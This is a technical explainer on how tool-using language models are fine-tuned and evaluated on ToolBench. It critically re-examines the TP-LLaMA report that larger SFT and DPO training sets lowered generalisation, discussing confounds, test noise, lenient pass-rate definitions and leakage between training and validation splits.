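# When more fine-tuning data makes tool-using language models generalise worse

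## How language models are trained and tested as tool users

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. On its own it has no access to today's weather, a company's database or a shop's prices. Developers therefore connect the model to outside software, known as tools, and train it to write requests that the software can run. Most of a model's abilities come from pretraining on a very large body of text. Training for tool use usually comes later, in a much smaller round of fine-tuning on recorded examples.

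More fine-tuning examples normally help, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* that enlarging the training sets could lower their model's success on test tasks that combine tools from several categories. Other experiments have shown steady gains. Much of the disagreement depends on what researchers count as one training example and how they determine that a task is done.

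### A request and its trajectory

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training after pretraining, describes the basic loop. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. A surrounding program runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Most tools in this literature are web services with one or more APIs (application programming interfaces), the functions a service offers to other programs.

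Chen and colleagues give an example. A user who is organising a film festival wants three things: videos matching "award-winning" on the video site Vimeo, people from Vimeo's "film festival" category to invite as judges, and a streaming link for one particular YouTube video. Along with this query the model receives descriptions of three Vimeo functions, one YouTube function and a function called Finish, which ends the attempt. On the day of the test the Vimeo functions happened to be down. The model's successful attempt ran as follows:

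1. It called the Vimeo search with "award-winning" and got back an error about an invalid key.
2. It called the Vimeo function for related channels and got the same error.
3. It called the YouTube function with the video's ID and got back the title and other data.
4. It called Finish with a final answer containing the link.

The full record of calls and responses is a trajectory. Write $I$ for the instruction (the query plus the tool descriptions), $A_t$ for the model's action at step $t$ and $R_t$ for the tool's response. The context at step $t$ is then

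$$S_t = \{I, (A_1, R_1), \dots, (A_{t-1}, R_{t-1})\},$$

and the model's job is to produce $A_t$ given $S_t$.

This trajectory can supply four training samples. The first has $I$ as its context and the first call as its target. The second adds the first call and the first error to the context and has the second call as its target, and so on up to Finish. The samples overlap heavily, because the context of the last one contains everything in the other three. Chen and colleagues got 184,816 such samples from 42,192 trajectories, or about 4.4 each. Lambert also describes an alternative, which is to keep a conversation whole and train on all the model's turns at once. A set of "10,000 samples" may therefore contain 10,000 different requests or, at Chen and colleagues' rate, only about 2,300.

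### ToolBench and its search trees

Writing trajectories by hand is slow. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write them. Chen and colleagues trained and tested on the resulting collection, ToolBench. It is still in use, and *ToolOmni* (2026) describes it as an ideal testbed for generalisation.

Qin and colleagues took 16,464 APIs from 3,451 tools on RapidAPI Hub, an online marketplace that sorts its tools into 49 categories such as sports, finance and weather. They showed ChatGPT the documentation of a few APIs, along with three handwritten examples, and asked it to write user requests that would need those APIs. For requests involving several tools, they drew two to five tools from the same category or the same "collection" (a finer grouping, such as database APIs, that can cut across categories), because tools picked at random are rarely related. The requests can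 still be a little strange. In one example from the prompt, a user wants cat facts and basketball news to help name a kitten after Kobe, and also a hotel for the party. The process produced nearly 200,000 requests, of which 87,413 need a single tool, 84,815 need several tools from one category and 25,251 need several tools from one collection.

ChatGPT then had to carry out the instructions, and it often failed when it could follow only one path of calls. Qin and colleagues therefore used a depth-first search. If a path looked hopeless, ChatGPT called "Finish by Giving Up" and returned to an earlier point. There, a prompt listed its previous attempts from that point and told it to try something different. The search stopped when one path reached a final answer. In a trial on the collection-based instructions, ChatGPT passed 62.8% with this search and 27.6% without it. Qin and colleagues kept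 only the solved cases, which gave them 126,486 pairs of an instruction and a solution path.

The search produces a tree that contains failed branches as well as the successful path. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned only on the successful paths, while Chen and colleagues also used the failed branches to build preference pairs. In their example tree, the successful path runs through nodes 0, 9, 12, 13, 14 and 15. The search had tried nodes 1 and 3 from the same starting point before reaching node 9, and had tried node 10 before reaching node 12. This gives three preference pairs: 9 over 1, 9 over 3, and 12 over 10. Chen and colleagues discarded trees without failed branches because they yield no pairs. The remaining 42,192 trees gave 69,393 pairs, about 1.6 per instruction.

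In one of these pairs, a user wants the details, reviews and offers for a product on Amazon, plus some search results. The record so far already contains the details and reviews. The preferred next step fetches the offers, and the dispreferred step fetches the details again. The ranking is clearly right here. In general, though, a step counts as dispreferred because nothing below it in the tree reached an answer, not because anyone judged the call itself, so some dispreferred steps may have been sensible.

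### The two losses

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce a quantity called the loss. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the loss measures how improbable the model finds the recorded good output. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) gives the usual form for tool trajectories. On a single example $z$, written out as a string of tokens, the loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SFT}}(z) = -\sum_{i \in M(z)} \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}),$$

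and the loss on a training set is the average over its examples. Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with those parameters. The symbol $z_i$ is the token at position $i$, the tokens $z_1$ to $z_{i-1}$ are everything before it, and $M(z)$ is the set of positions that the model itself has to write. If the model gives the recorded token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11.

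Restricting the sum to $M(z)$ leaves the tools' responses out of the loss. The model can still use them as context, but it isn't trained to predict what Vimeo's server will send back. *ACC* (2026) splits the same sum by turn. In the film festival example, three terms concern the choice of the next call and one concerns the final answer. *ACC* treats this as a weakness, because nearly all the supervision is local and an early tool response affects training only through the tokens that come after it.

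Splitting a trajectory into samples doesn't change the total loss if only the last turn of each sample is counted, apart from differences in how the software averages. If earlier turns are counted too, the model is trained on the first Vimeo call four times.

SFT has only good examples to work with. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains on preference pairs. It compares the model with a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For an output $y$ in a context $x$, let

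$$\rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is positive if training has made $y$ more probable than it was under the reference and negative if it has made $y$ less probable. The loss on one pair is then

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big),$$

and the full loss is again an average, this time over all the pairs. The preferred output is $y_w$ and the dispreferred output $y_l$ ("w" and "l" for winner and loser). The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that governs how strongly the method ties the model to the reference.

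The formula comes from an older problem: find the model that earns the highest reward $r(x,y)$ subject to a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the reference. The solution has the form

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. A standard model of preferences, due to Bradley and Terry, sets the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for both outputs and drops out of the difference. What remains is the DPO loss, with no separate reward model to train.

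At the start of training, the model equals the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If $\beta = 0.5$, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and training doubles the probability of the preferred step and halves that of the dispreferred one, the loss on that pair falls to 0.41. The loss falls to the same value if the preferred step becomes half as probable and the dispreferred step an eighth as probable, so DPO can go wrong by making the preferred step less probable while still reducing the loss.

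### Updates, batches and epochs

At each step, training software takes a batch, a small group of samples from the training set. It computes how the loss on that batch would change with each parameter, then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This move is called a gradient update. An epoch is one pass through the training set. Qin and colleagues trained for two epochs with batches of 64. If each of their 126,486 solution paths counts as one sample, that comes to just under 4,000 updates.

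Updating every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses less by freezing each original weight matrix $W_0$ and training two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W_0 + BA$.

Some later work replaces recorded examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and a reward function scores them. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the model answers the same question many times. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable.

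### Test scenarios and pass rates

Researchers divide their data into a training set for computing gradient updates, a validation set for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, and a test set reserved for the final measurement. Overfitting means that a model has adapted to peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. The classic sign is loss that keeps falling on the training set while rising on the validation set. Researchers who make this comparison assume that the validation examples are in-distribution, meaning drawn from the same source and by the same process as the training examples. Test data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ from the training data in a way that can be specified.

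ToolBench has six test scenarios, which differ in how tools are combined and in what is new to the model. Qin and colleagues label the groups of scenarios I1 to I3, while Chen and colleagues label them G1 to G3.

| Scenario | Tools needed for one instruction | What is unseen | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1-Ins. | One | The instruction | 200 |
| G1-Tool | One | The tool, from a familiar category | 200 |
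| G1-Cat. | One | The tool and its whole category | 200 |
| G2-Ins. | Several, from one category | The instruction | 200 |
| G2-Cat. | Several, from one category | The tools and their whole category | 200 |
| G3-Ins. | Several, from one collection, possibly of different categories | The instruction | 100 |

Chen and colleagues cite G3-Ins. as an example of strong generalisation, but by definition its tools occur in ToolBench's training data and only the requests are new. The requests are difficult because they require combining tools across categories, and only about one in eight of the generated instructions involves this. The "unseen" labels also refer to ToolBench's full training set, so if a model trains on a small random part of it, that part may not include some of the tools that count as seen.

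The main score is the pass rate, which has had two definitions. Chen and colleagues apply the original one, under which a task passes if the model calls Finish with a final answer within 200 steps and the answer contains no apologetic words such as "sorry" or "apologize". The answer doesn't have to be right or complete. The film-festival answer therefore passes, although it meets only one of the user's three wishes.

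The revised definition uses a GPT model as judge. In Chen and colleagues' account, a trajectory without a final answer fails. If there is an answer, the judge decides whether it resolves the query. If it does not, the judge decides whether the available tools could have resolved the query, and the trajectory passes if the judge considers the task unsolvable. Qin and colleagues' own rules are even more lenient towards giving up. A model that gives up passes if the task is unsolvable, or if the task is solvable but the model has tried all the APIs and learned nothing useful.

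This rule makes the score depend heavily on whether the judge labels a task solvable. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran ChatGPT with depth-first search three times on the 200 tasks of G1-Ins. In each run, the judge marked only 17 to 22 answers as solving their task, but the pass rate was between 46.5% and 55.0%, mostly because the judge labelled 54 to 68 tasks unsolvable. Without the search, it labelled only 23 to 40 of the same tasks unsolvable. The tools had also become less reliable, and only 44.4% of the API calls in Guo and colleagues' survey succeeded.

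Chen and colleagues had the same problem when their final model, TP-LLaMA, scored 0.35 on G3-Ins. with one version of GPT-3.5 as judge and 0.69 with another. Pass rates from different papers, or from different months, are therefore hardly comparable, and a difference between two models is informative only if the same judge scored both under the same conditions. Guo and colleagues responded by simulating unavailable APIs and scoring only the 765 of the 1,100 tasks that a panel of three stronger models classified as solvable. This left only 61 of the 100 G3-Ins. tasks. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) adds a score for whether the final answer meets the user's request, regardless of how the model reached it.

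The other benchmark that recurs in this literature is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). It checks the structure of each tool call, which avoids the need to run every tool (Patil, Mao and colleagues, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*). Its fourth version, announced on the Gorilla project's page in July 2025, adds tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format.

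### What a larger training set can mean

A training set can grow by including more instructions, which bring new requests and new tool responses. It can also grow by including more samples per instruction, for example by using all four steps of the film-festival trajectory instead of only one. These extra samples share their query, their tool descriptions and much of their history with an existing sample. People sometimes also say "more training data" when they mean more passes over the same samples, which lengthens training but adds no information.

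The number of instructions, samples per instruction and passes through the data are easy to confuse because the training software treats them alike. With batches of 16, a run makes 250 gradient updates whether it uses 4,000 instructions with one sample each, 1,000 instructions with four samples each, or 1,000 instructions with one sample each and four passes through the data. But the run with 4,000 instructions shows the model four times as many different requests as either of the others, and for a test on unfamiliar requests that difference could easily matter more than the number of updates.

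Doubling the number of fine-tuning instructions while keeping the number of epochs fixed also doubles the number of updates. If performance then drops, the cause may be the added examples or the longer training. Only a comparison that holds the number of updates constant can separate the two effects.

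## The TP-LLaMA experiments on training-set size

Chen and colleagues started from LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023 with seven billion parameters. Qin and colleagues had already fine-tuned it on ToolBench and named the result ToolLLaMA. Chen and colleagues added a second stage of training, on the preference pairs from the failed branches, and named their model TP-LLaMA, short for ToolPrefer-LLaMA. Their finding about training-set size takes up only part of one paragraph in an appendix, where they explain why they trained on so little of the data they had prepared.

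### The two training stages

The first stage was SFT on 11,142 samples (6% of those available) for two epochs, with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters). The second was DPO on 8,202 preference pairs (12% of those available) for one epoch, with a batch size of 8, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The stages took about 4.6 and 3.2 hours respectively on eight A100 GPUs.

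Each pair compares a step on the successful path with a failed step from the same point. Chen and colleagues considered pairing whole successful paths with whole failed ones. They decided against it because a model trained that way might learn only to tell good endings from bad ones for particular instructions, and because the model has to choose one call at a time anyway. The paper doesn't test this reasoning with an experiment comparing the two kinds of pair. The failed steps are ChatGPT's, recorded when it built the search trees. ETO, which another group developed at about the same time, has the fine-tuned model attempt the tasks itself and trains it on its own failures.

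Chen and colleagues measured what the preference stage adds by comparing TP-LLaMA with a model trained only with SFT. They had removed trees without failed branches from the SFT data as well as the preference data, so that both stages drew on the same kind of instruction.

TP-LLaMA passed an average of 65% of tasks across the six ToolBench scenarios, compared with 53% for the SFT-only model. The gap was widest on G3-Ins., the scenario that combines tools from several categories, where TP-LLaMA passed 61% and the SFT-only model passed 35%. ChatGPT with the same depth-first search passed 21% there. TP-LLaMA also needed fewer steps to finish, averaging 22.6 compared with 32.1 for the SFT-only model.

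Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with three other base models similar in size to LLaMA-2. The preference stage also raised their pass rates on G3-Ins., from 0.27 to 0.57 for Mistral-7B, from 0.49 to 0.65 for Qwen1.5-7B and from 0.29 to 0.68 for Gemma-7B.

### Sixteen settings and one reported failure

Chen and colleagues chose the sizes for these runs by training on sets of different sizes and comparing the results. They started from 42,192 search trees, which had yielded 184,816 SFT samples and 69,393 preference pairs, and set a small part aside for validation. They then drew training sets either by instruction, taking every sample belonging to each chosen instruction, or by sample, picking samples one at a time.

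The TP-LLaMA experiments used nine combinations of SFT and DPO training-set sizes with data sampled by instruction, ranging from 2,500 to 10,000 instructions for SFT and from 5,000 to 32,192 for DPO. They used seven combinations with data sampled individually, ranging from 10,000 to 183,561 samples for SFT and from 10,000 to 68,951 preference pairs for DPO.

After "small-scale tests" of these settings, the TP-LLaMA researchers concluded that a larger training set may lower performance in scenarios that call for strong generalisation. Their only example is a run with 44,412 SFT samples and 41,226 pairs, where the pass rate on G3-Ins. dropped to 0.36, "possibly due to overfitting". They don't explain the drop further or report training or validation losses, which might have supported the overfitting explanation. They also don't report pass rates for the other settings they rejected.

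The published numbers don't show whether the larger SFT set or the larger DPO set caused the drop to 0.36, because both sets grew together. That score is 25 points below the chosen model's and almost the same as the SFT-only model's 0.35. However, the SFT-only model was trained on the small SFT set, so the similar scores don't establish that the larger sets erased the gains from DPO. Chen and colleagues don't report a score for a model trained with SFT on 44,412 samples and no DPO. If that model had scored 0.2, the larger SFT stage would have caused the drop and DPO would have partly reversed it, whereas a score of 0.5 would mean that DPO caused the drop.

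### What the sizes imply

Chen and colleagues give the ranges for sampling by instruction as numbers of instructions, but the chosen and failing settings as numbers of samples. They can be compared using the average yield per instruction, which is $184{,}816 / 42{,}192 \approx 4.38$ SFT samples and $69{,}393 / 42{,}192 \approx 1.64$ preference pairs. The number of updates can be calculated from the batch sizes and epochs, assuming these were the same in every run, which the appendix does not specify. The rows marked "inferred" below come from these calculations, not from the paper.

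| | Chosen setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| SFT samples | 11,142 | 44,412 |
| SFT instructions (inferred) | about 2,500 | about 10,100 |
| SFT updates (inferred) | about 1,390 | about 5,550 |
| Preference pairs | 8,202 | 41,226 |
| DPO instructions (inferred) | about 5,000 | about 25,100 |
| DPO updates (inferred) | about 1,030 | about 5,150 |
| Pass rate on G3-Ins. | 0.61 | 0.36 |

The conversion clears up what the 11,142 items are. Chen and colleagues call them "expert trajectories" in one version of the paper and "instances" in the conference version. If they were whole trajectories, one per instruction, they would exceed the SFT range. If they are samples, they correspond to about 2,500 instructions, which is the bottom of that range.

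The 8,202 pairs likewise come to about 5,000 instructions, the bottom of the DPO range. So the best of the nine settings was the smallest in both dimensions. Scores might have kept rising with even less data, perhaps 1,000 instructions, so the sweep gives no reason to think that 2,500 and 5,000 instructions are the right amounts. At most, it supports the claim that smaller was better among the sizes tried.

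Both training sets are apparently random draws from the same pool, so the examples added in the larger set should be, on average, no worse than the rest and no less relevant to the test. Bad data is therefore a poor explanation of the drop, unless longer training on equally flawed data makes the flaws matter more. Comparisons between datasets from different sources rarely support this inference.

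The length of training increased with the number of examples. Based on the inferred figures, the model trained on the larger set received about four times as many SFT updates and five times as many DPO updates. If the longer training caused the problem, training on the small set for as many updates might have produced even worse results.

Two extra runs would have helped a lot in separating these explanations. One would train on the small sets for eight epochs of SFT and five of DPO, roughly matching the larger run's number of updates. The other would train on the larger sets but stop after about 1,390 SFT updates and 1,030 DPO updates, so that the model sees more varied examples than in the chosen run without training for longer.

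Chen and colleagues may already have had something close to the second comparison. When they drew samples individually, they started with 10,000 SFT samples, which would take 1,250 updates, slightly fewer than the chosen setting. Samples drawn this way from a pool of 184,816 rarely share an instruction. If every instruction had an average number of samples, the 10,000 would cover roughly 9,000 instructions, compared with 2,500 in the chosen setting. A pass rate for such a run, with a DPO stage of matching size, would show the effect of more instructions without longer training, but the appendix doesn't include one.

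### Could the drop be chance?

G3-Ins. has only 100 tasks. If both models faced all of them, the standard error of the difference between the two pass rates, treating the two sets of results as independent, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{100} + \frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{100}} \approx 0.07.$$

The observed gap of 0.25 is more than three and a half times that, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.38. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which tasks were on the test.

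That calculation assumes 100 tasks, but the appendix does not give the number of tasks in the "small-scale tests". A pass rate of 0.36 could be 36 out of 100 or 9 out of 25. With 25 tasks for the larger setting and 100 for the chosen one, the standard error rises to 0.11 and the gap is 2.3 standard errors. That would still be suggestive if this were the only comparison made.

Chen and colleagues tried sixteen settings and picked out one failure to illustrate a trend. Suppose all sixteen models had the same true pass rate of about 0.5, and each was tested on its own random 100 tasks. The best and worst would then differ by about 0.18 on average by chance. With 50 tasks each, the average difference would be 0.25, the size of the published drop. If the real settings shared their test tasks, the gap due to chance would probably be somewhat smaller.

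The 0.61 is more reliable than the 0.36. The same procedure gave between 0.57 and 0.68 on G3-Ins. with the three other base models, so a score near 0.6 seems typical after a small amount of DPO training. The 0.36 apparently comes from one training run of one base model. The selection and order of training samples can also change the score, and the formula above doesn't account for this.

In the checklist that the conference requires, Chen and colleagues say they left out error bars because of the computation required. That is understandable for training, which would take around 34 hours in the larger setting if time grows in proportion to data, compared with 8 hours in the chosen one. But repeating the test on the 100 G3-Ins. tasks would take only about 80 minutes at their reported 49 seconds per query.

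Repeated tests would have been useful, because ToolBench scores vary even when the model stays the same. When Guo and colleagues ran ChatGPT without the search three times on 200 single-tool tasks, the pass rates were 33.0%, 31.5% and 37.5% under the revised definition. That six-point range is much smaller than 25 points, but the difference could be larger if some APIs went down or came back between the sweep and the final test.

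The way Chen and colleagues chose the setting also biases the comparison. They had a validation set, but they justify their choice with a result on G3-Ins., a test scenario. The validation set was probably under 1% of the data, since the largest settings for sampling by sample leave out only 1,255 samples and 442 pairs. If the sweep used the same tasks as the final test, the 0.61 is somewhat inflated, because picking the best of several noisy scores favours settings that scored well on those tasks by chance.

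### What G3-Ins. measures

"Strong generalisation" is a generous label for G3-Ins., where only the requests, and perhaps the particular combinations of tools, are new. The same ChatGPT procedure produced both these requests and the training requests. Chen and colleagues report no sweep results for G1-Cat. or G2-Cat., the scenarios with the most unfamiliar tools.

TP-LLaMA's main results give little evidence that more novel scenarios are harder. On single-tool tasks, it scored 0.55 when only the request was new, 0.65 when the tool was new and 0.80 when the category was new. Presumably the tasks differ in other ways, such as how many of their APIs still work. Whatever the reason, a low score on one scenario is weak evidence that the model struggles with unfamiliar material.

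The larger training set probably also contained more instructions of the kind G3-Ins. tests. If the random draws kept ToolBench's proportion of about one in eight, the number of these instructions grew from about 300 to 1,300 in the SFT set and from about 600 to 3,200 in the DPO set. More of the scenario's tools would also have appeared in training. The model trained on more data therefore probably had four or five times as much practice at this kind of task, yet it scored lower. That is hard to explain by saying that the test lies too far from the training data.

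Overfitting could still be the cause if the model memorised the training requests so closely that it handled new ones badly. But G1-Ins. and G2-Ins. also combine familiar tools with new requests, so the model should have done worse there too. Pass rates on those two scenarios, which have 200 tasks each, would have been a better check than the pass rate on G3-Ins.

A more mundane possibility is that the original pass rate partly reflects how readily a model gives up, since it counts whether the model finishes with an answer. In the film-festival task, where the Vimeo functions were down, the SFT-only model explored eight paths. It repeated calls to the broken functions on nearly all of them, then gave up without trying the YouTube function that worked. TP-LLaMA called that function and passed with a partial answer. Chen and colleagues remark that TP-LLaMA tends to attempt partial answers,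 while ToolLLaMA is more likely to abandon a task.

The score could have fallen from 0.61 to 0.36 because the model gave up more often after longer training, even if it was no worse at combining tools. Counting how the larger model's failed attempts ended would show whether this happened and would need no new training, but the appendix doesn't include such a count.

### Results under the revised pass rate

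Chen and colleagues retested their main models under the revised, GPT-judged definition. Two versions of GPT-3.5 each judged every attempt seven times. The gpt-3.5-turbo-16k judge was stricter and more consistent than gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, and the two differed mainly over which requests were solvable. The pass rates on G3-Ins. were as follows.

| Model | Original definition | Revised, stricter judge | Revised, more lenient judge |
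|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| SFT only, chosen size | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| TP-LLaMA, chosen size | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| TP-LLaMA, larger size | 0.36 | not reported | not reported |

TP-LLaMA still leads the SFT-only model, but the lead shrinks from 0.26 to 0.07 with one judge and 0.09 with the other. With 100 tasks, those smaller leads are only a little more than one standard error. Chen and colleagues were mainly concerned with the narrower lead over ToolLLaMA. They attribute it partly to differences in how readily the models give up, which matter less when a judge can excuse a failure by ruling the task unsolvable. They also attribute it to the access limits of their RapidAPI accounts, since some APIs allowed only five calls a month and tasks with several tools were affected most.

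The missing entries in the last row are important because, if the larger model lost its 25 points for the same reason that the chosen model had gained its 26, the loss under the revised definition might be well under 10 points, which a test with 100 tasks could easily miss. The appendix does not specify which definition was used for the 0.36. It was presumably the original one, because the chosen model scores 0.35 under the revised definition and the stricter judge, so a score of 0.36 under the revised definition would not be a drop.

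The table also shows that ToolLLaMA's low score on G3-Ins. under the original definition is not reliable further evidence that more data does harm. ToolLLaMA scored 0.17, half as well as the SFT-only model, despite having trained on far more instructions. But Chen and colleagues calculated that score from stored answers in ToolBench's online repository, and they suspect that these came from a different version or different conditions. When they ran both models afresh, ToolLLaMA scored three points lower than the SFT-only model with the stricter judge and eight points higher with the more lenient one.

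### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the sweep, with LLaMA-2-7B or a newer model. The closest later experiment on preference pairs for tool calls is in *TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, 2026). It paired about 4.5 million calls from successful recorded conversations with small language models' answers at the same points. The small models' answers, with mistakes such as a wrong function name or a missing argument, were the dispreferred outputs.

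They then trained Granite-4.1-3B, a three-billion-parameter IBM model, on four separate slices of up to 50,000 pairs each. That is more pairs than in the setting that failed for Chen and colleagues, but the result was quite different. Accuracy on BFCL's "live" category rose from 76.54% to 77.55%, with a standard deviation of 0.17 points across the four slices. Accuracy on the memory category rose by 1.13 points, though with a standard deviation of 1.12, and on one other category it fell by about 0.2 points.

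So tens of thousands of preference pairs don't necessarily ruin a tool-using model, but the experiment doesn't refute the TP-LLaMA finding. Pötzsch and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters (LoRA), and half of their loss was ordinary SFT on the preferred call, which helps keep good calls probable. They also tried only one training-set size, so they can't show whether 10,000 pairs would have worked better.

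Scores varied little across slices. If TP-LLaMA runs varied as little, the random choice of training examples could not account for a 25-point difference. But ToolBench scores, unlike BFCL scores, can depend on whether a film site's API is working that day, so this comparison makes them look more stable than they are.

Pötzsch and colleagues also trained the same model on preference data from an earlier project called ToolRM, with the same settings and the same limit of 50,000 pairs per slice. Accuracy fell to 75.20% on the live category and by about five points on the memory category. The source of the pairs therefore determined whether the model improved or got worse on these two categories.

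## Sampling by instruction or by sample, and what validation can detect

Chen and colleagues drew some of their training sets by instruction and others by sample. This choice affects how much information a set of a given size contains and whether a validation set can detect overfitting.

### Why samples from one instruction count for less

Samples from one trajectory share much of their context, so a model that handles the second step of the film-festival task well will probably handle the third well too. Four such samples therefore carry less information than four from unrelated requests.

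Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. Suppose $n$ samples come in groups of $m$, each sample's score has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two scores in the same group have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average score is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big).$$

The factor $\sigma^2/n$ is the usual variance for independent samples. Each sample also has $m-1$ siblings in its group, and each sibling adds a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$. The average is therefore only as precise as an average over

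$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent samples, which is the effective sample size. Take a validation set of 1,000 samples, four per instruction, with $\rho = 0.5$. Its effective size is 400, and an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points rather than the 1.6 points that independent samples would give. If $\rho$ were 1, the set would be worth only 250 samples, which is the number of instructions.

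The formula applies directly to validation and test scores but is only a rough guide for training. A gradient is also an average over samples, so overlapping samples make it noisier in the same way. However, $\rho$ can change as the model learns, and Chen and colleagues don't estimate it for ToolBench.

### How many instructions a draw reaches

Assume for simplicity that every ToolBench instruction has exactly the average of 4.38 SFT samples. Drawing 11,142 of the 184,816 samples individually selects a fraction $f = 0.060$ of them. An instruction is missed only if none of its samples are drawn, which happens with probability $(1-f)^{4.38} \approx 0.76$. The draw therefore covers about 24% of the 42,192 instructions, or roughly 10,000. Drawing by instruction, as in the chosen TP-LLaMA setting, covers only about 2,500.

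With $\rho = 0.5$, the effective sizes are about 10,100 for the individual draw and 4,100 for the draw by instruction. Both sets need the same number of gradient updates and contain the same mix of early and late steps on average, so drawing samples individually looks like the better way to build a training set of a fixed size. This no longer holds if instructions are scarce. ChatGPT had to generate a whole search tree for every ToolBench instruction, and someone who has paid for 2,500 trees has little reason to discard three quarters of the steps.

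### Leakage into the validation set

If researchers draw the validation samples individually too, the training set can contain their answers. Suppose the third step of the film-festival task lands in the validation set and the fourth in the training set. The fourth sample's context contains the first three calls word for word, so the answer to the validation sample appears in the training data. If the loss counts earlier turns as well as the last one, training also teaches the model to produce that answer.

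Under the same assumption of equal groups, a validation sample has 3.38 siblings on average, and the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is $1-(1-f)^{3.38}$.

| SFT training samples | Share of the pool | Chance that a validation sample has a sibling in training |
|---|---|---|
| 11,142 | 6% | 19% |
| 44,412 | 24% | 60% |
| 183,561 | 99% | nearly 100% |

Real trajectories vary in length, and long ones contribute more validation samples with more siblings, so the 19% is probably a little low.

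Leakage grows with the training set. Suppose a model gets 70% of validation samples right when it has trained on a sibling and 50% otherwise, whatever the size of the training set. Its validation accuracy would then rise from 54% to 62% to 70% across the three sizes in the table. A reader would conclude that more data helps, even though performance on new requests had not changed. Leakage could also hide a real decline of several points.

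Leakage can't explain the drop Chen and colleagues reported, because leakage makes larger training sets look better and the G3-Ins. requests are new. It could explain why a validation set didn't reveal the drop, but their validation set may not have leaked. Their largest settings leave out 1,255 SFT samples and 442 preference pairs, which correspond to 287 and 269 instructions at the average yields per instruction. These counts are close enough that both may come from one group of whole instructions, although the researchers don't specify in the appendix how they formed the validation set.

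Researchers in other areas have run into the same problem. *Small Is Enough* (2026), which studies rewriting AI-edited text in a user's own style, has several rows of data for the same target paragraph and keeps all of them on the same side of the split. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) has up to 16 models' answers to the same question and splits the data by question.

*GRADE* (2026), a paper on representing AI agents' runs as graphs, first used a split that could put runs of the same task on both sides. When it kept all runs of a task together, an apparent gain on tau-bench, a benchmark of tool-using agents, shrank to about 60% of its former size. Another gain, on runs of a software-engineering agent, was no longer established. The paper's largest gain came from a collection with only one run per task, so this check couldn't test it.

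Researchers can prevent leakage by choosing the validation instructions first and removing all their samples from the pool before drawing the training set. They can then draw training samples individually and reach more instructions.

### What each kind of split can detect

At a minimum, a validation split keeps all samples from the same instruction on one side. Researchers can also hold out larger units, and each coarser split can detect failures that a finer one misses.

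| Unit on one side of the split | What is new in validation | Failure it can detect | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Often only one step of a familiar request | Failure to learn the training material | Memorising requests |
| Instruction | The request | Memorising requests | Dependence on familiar tools |
| Tool | The tool, from a familiar category | Memorising function names and argument formats | Dependence on habits that work across a category |
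| Category | All the tools in one subject area | Dependence on a category's habits | Dependence on the dataset's style |
| Source dataset | Tools, style and format together | Dependence on the dataset's style | Which of the differences caused the failure |

A split by instruction can still put very similar tasks in both the training and test sets. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of agents hijacked by planted instructions, divides 12,536 whole trajectories into training, validation and test sets. But every task template used to produce the trajectories occurs in all three sets, so the split tests new trajectories rather than new tasks. ToolBench may have a similar problem, because ChatGPT wrote its requests from sets of API descriptions, and two requests written from the same set can be nearly identical.

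Splitting by tool loses training data when instructions use several tools. Suppose researchers hold out 10% of the tools at random and each instruction uses three tools picked independently. Then 73% of instructions use only training tools, 0.1% use only held-out tools, and 27% mix the two. Researchers must remove the mixed instructions from the training set because they contain descriptions of held-out tools. Splitting by category loses much less data for the ToolBench instructions whose tools all come from one category.

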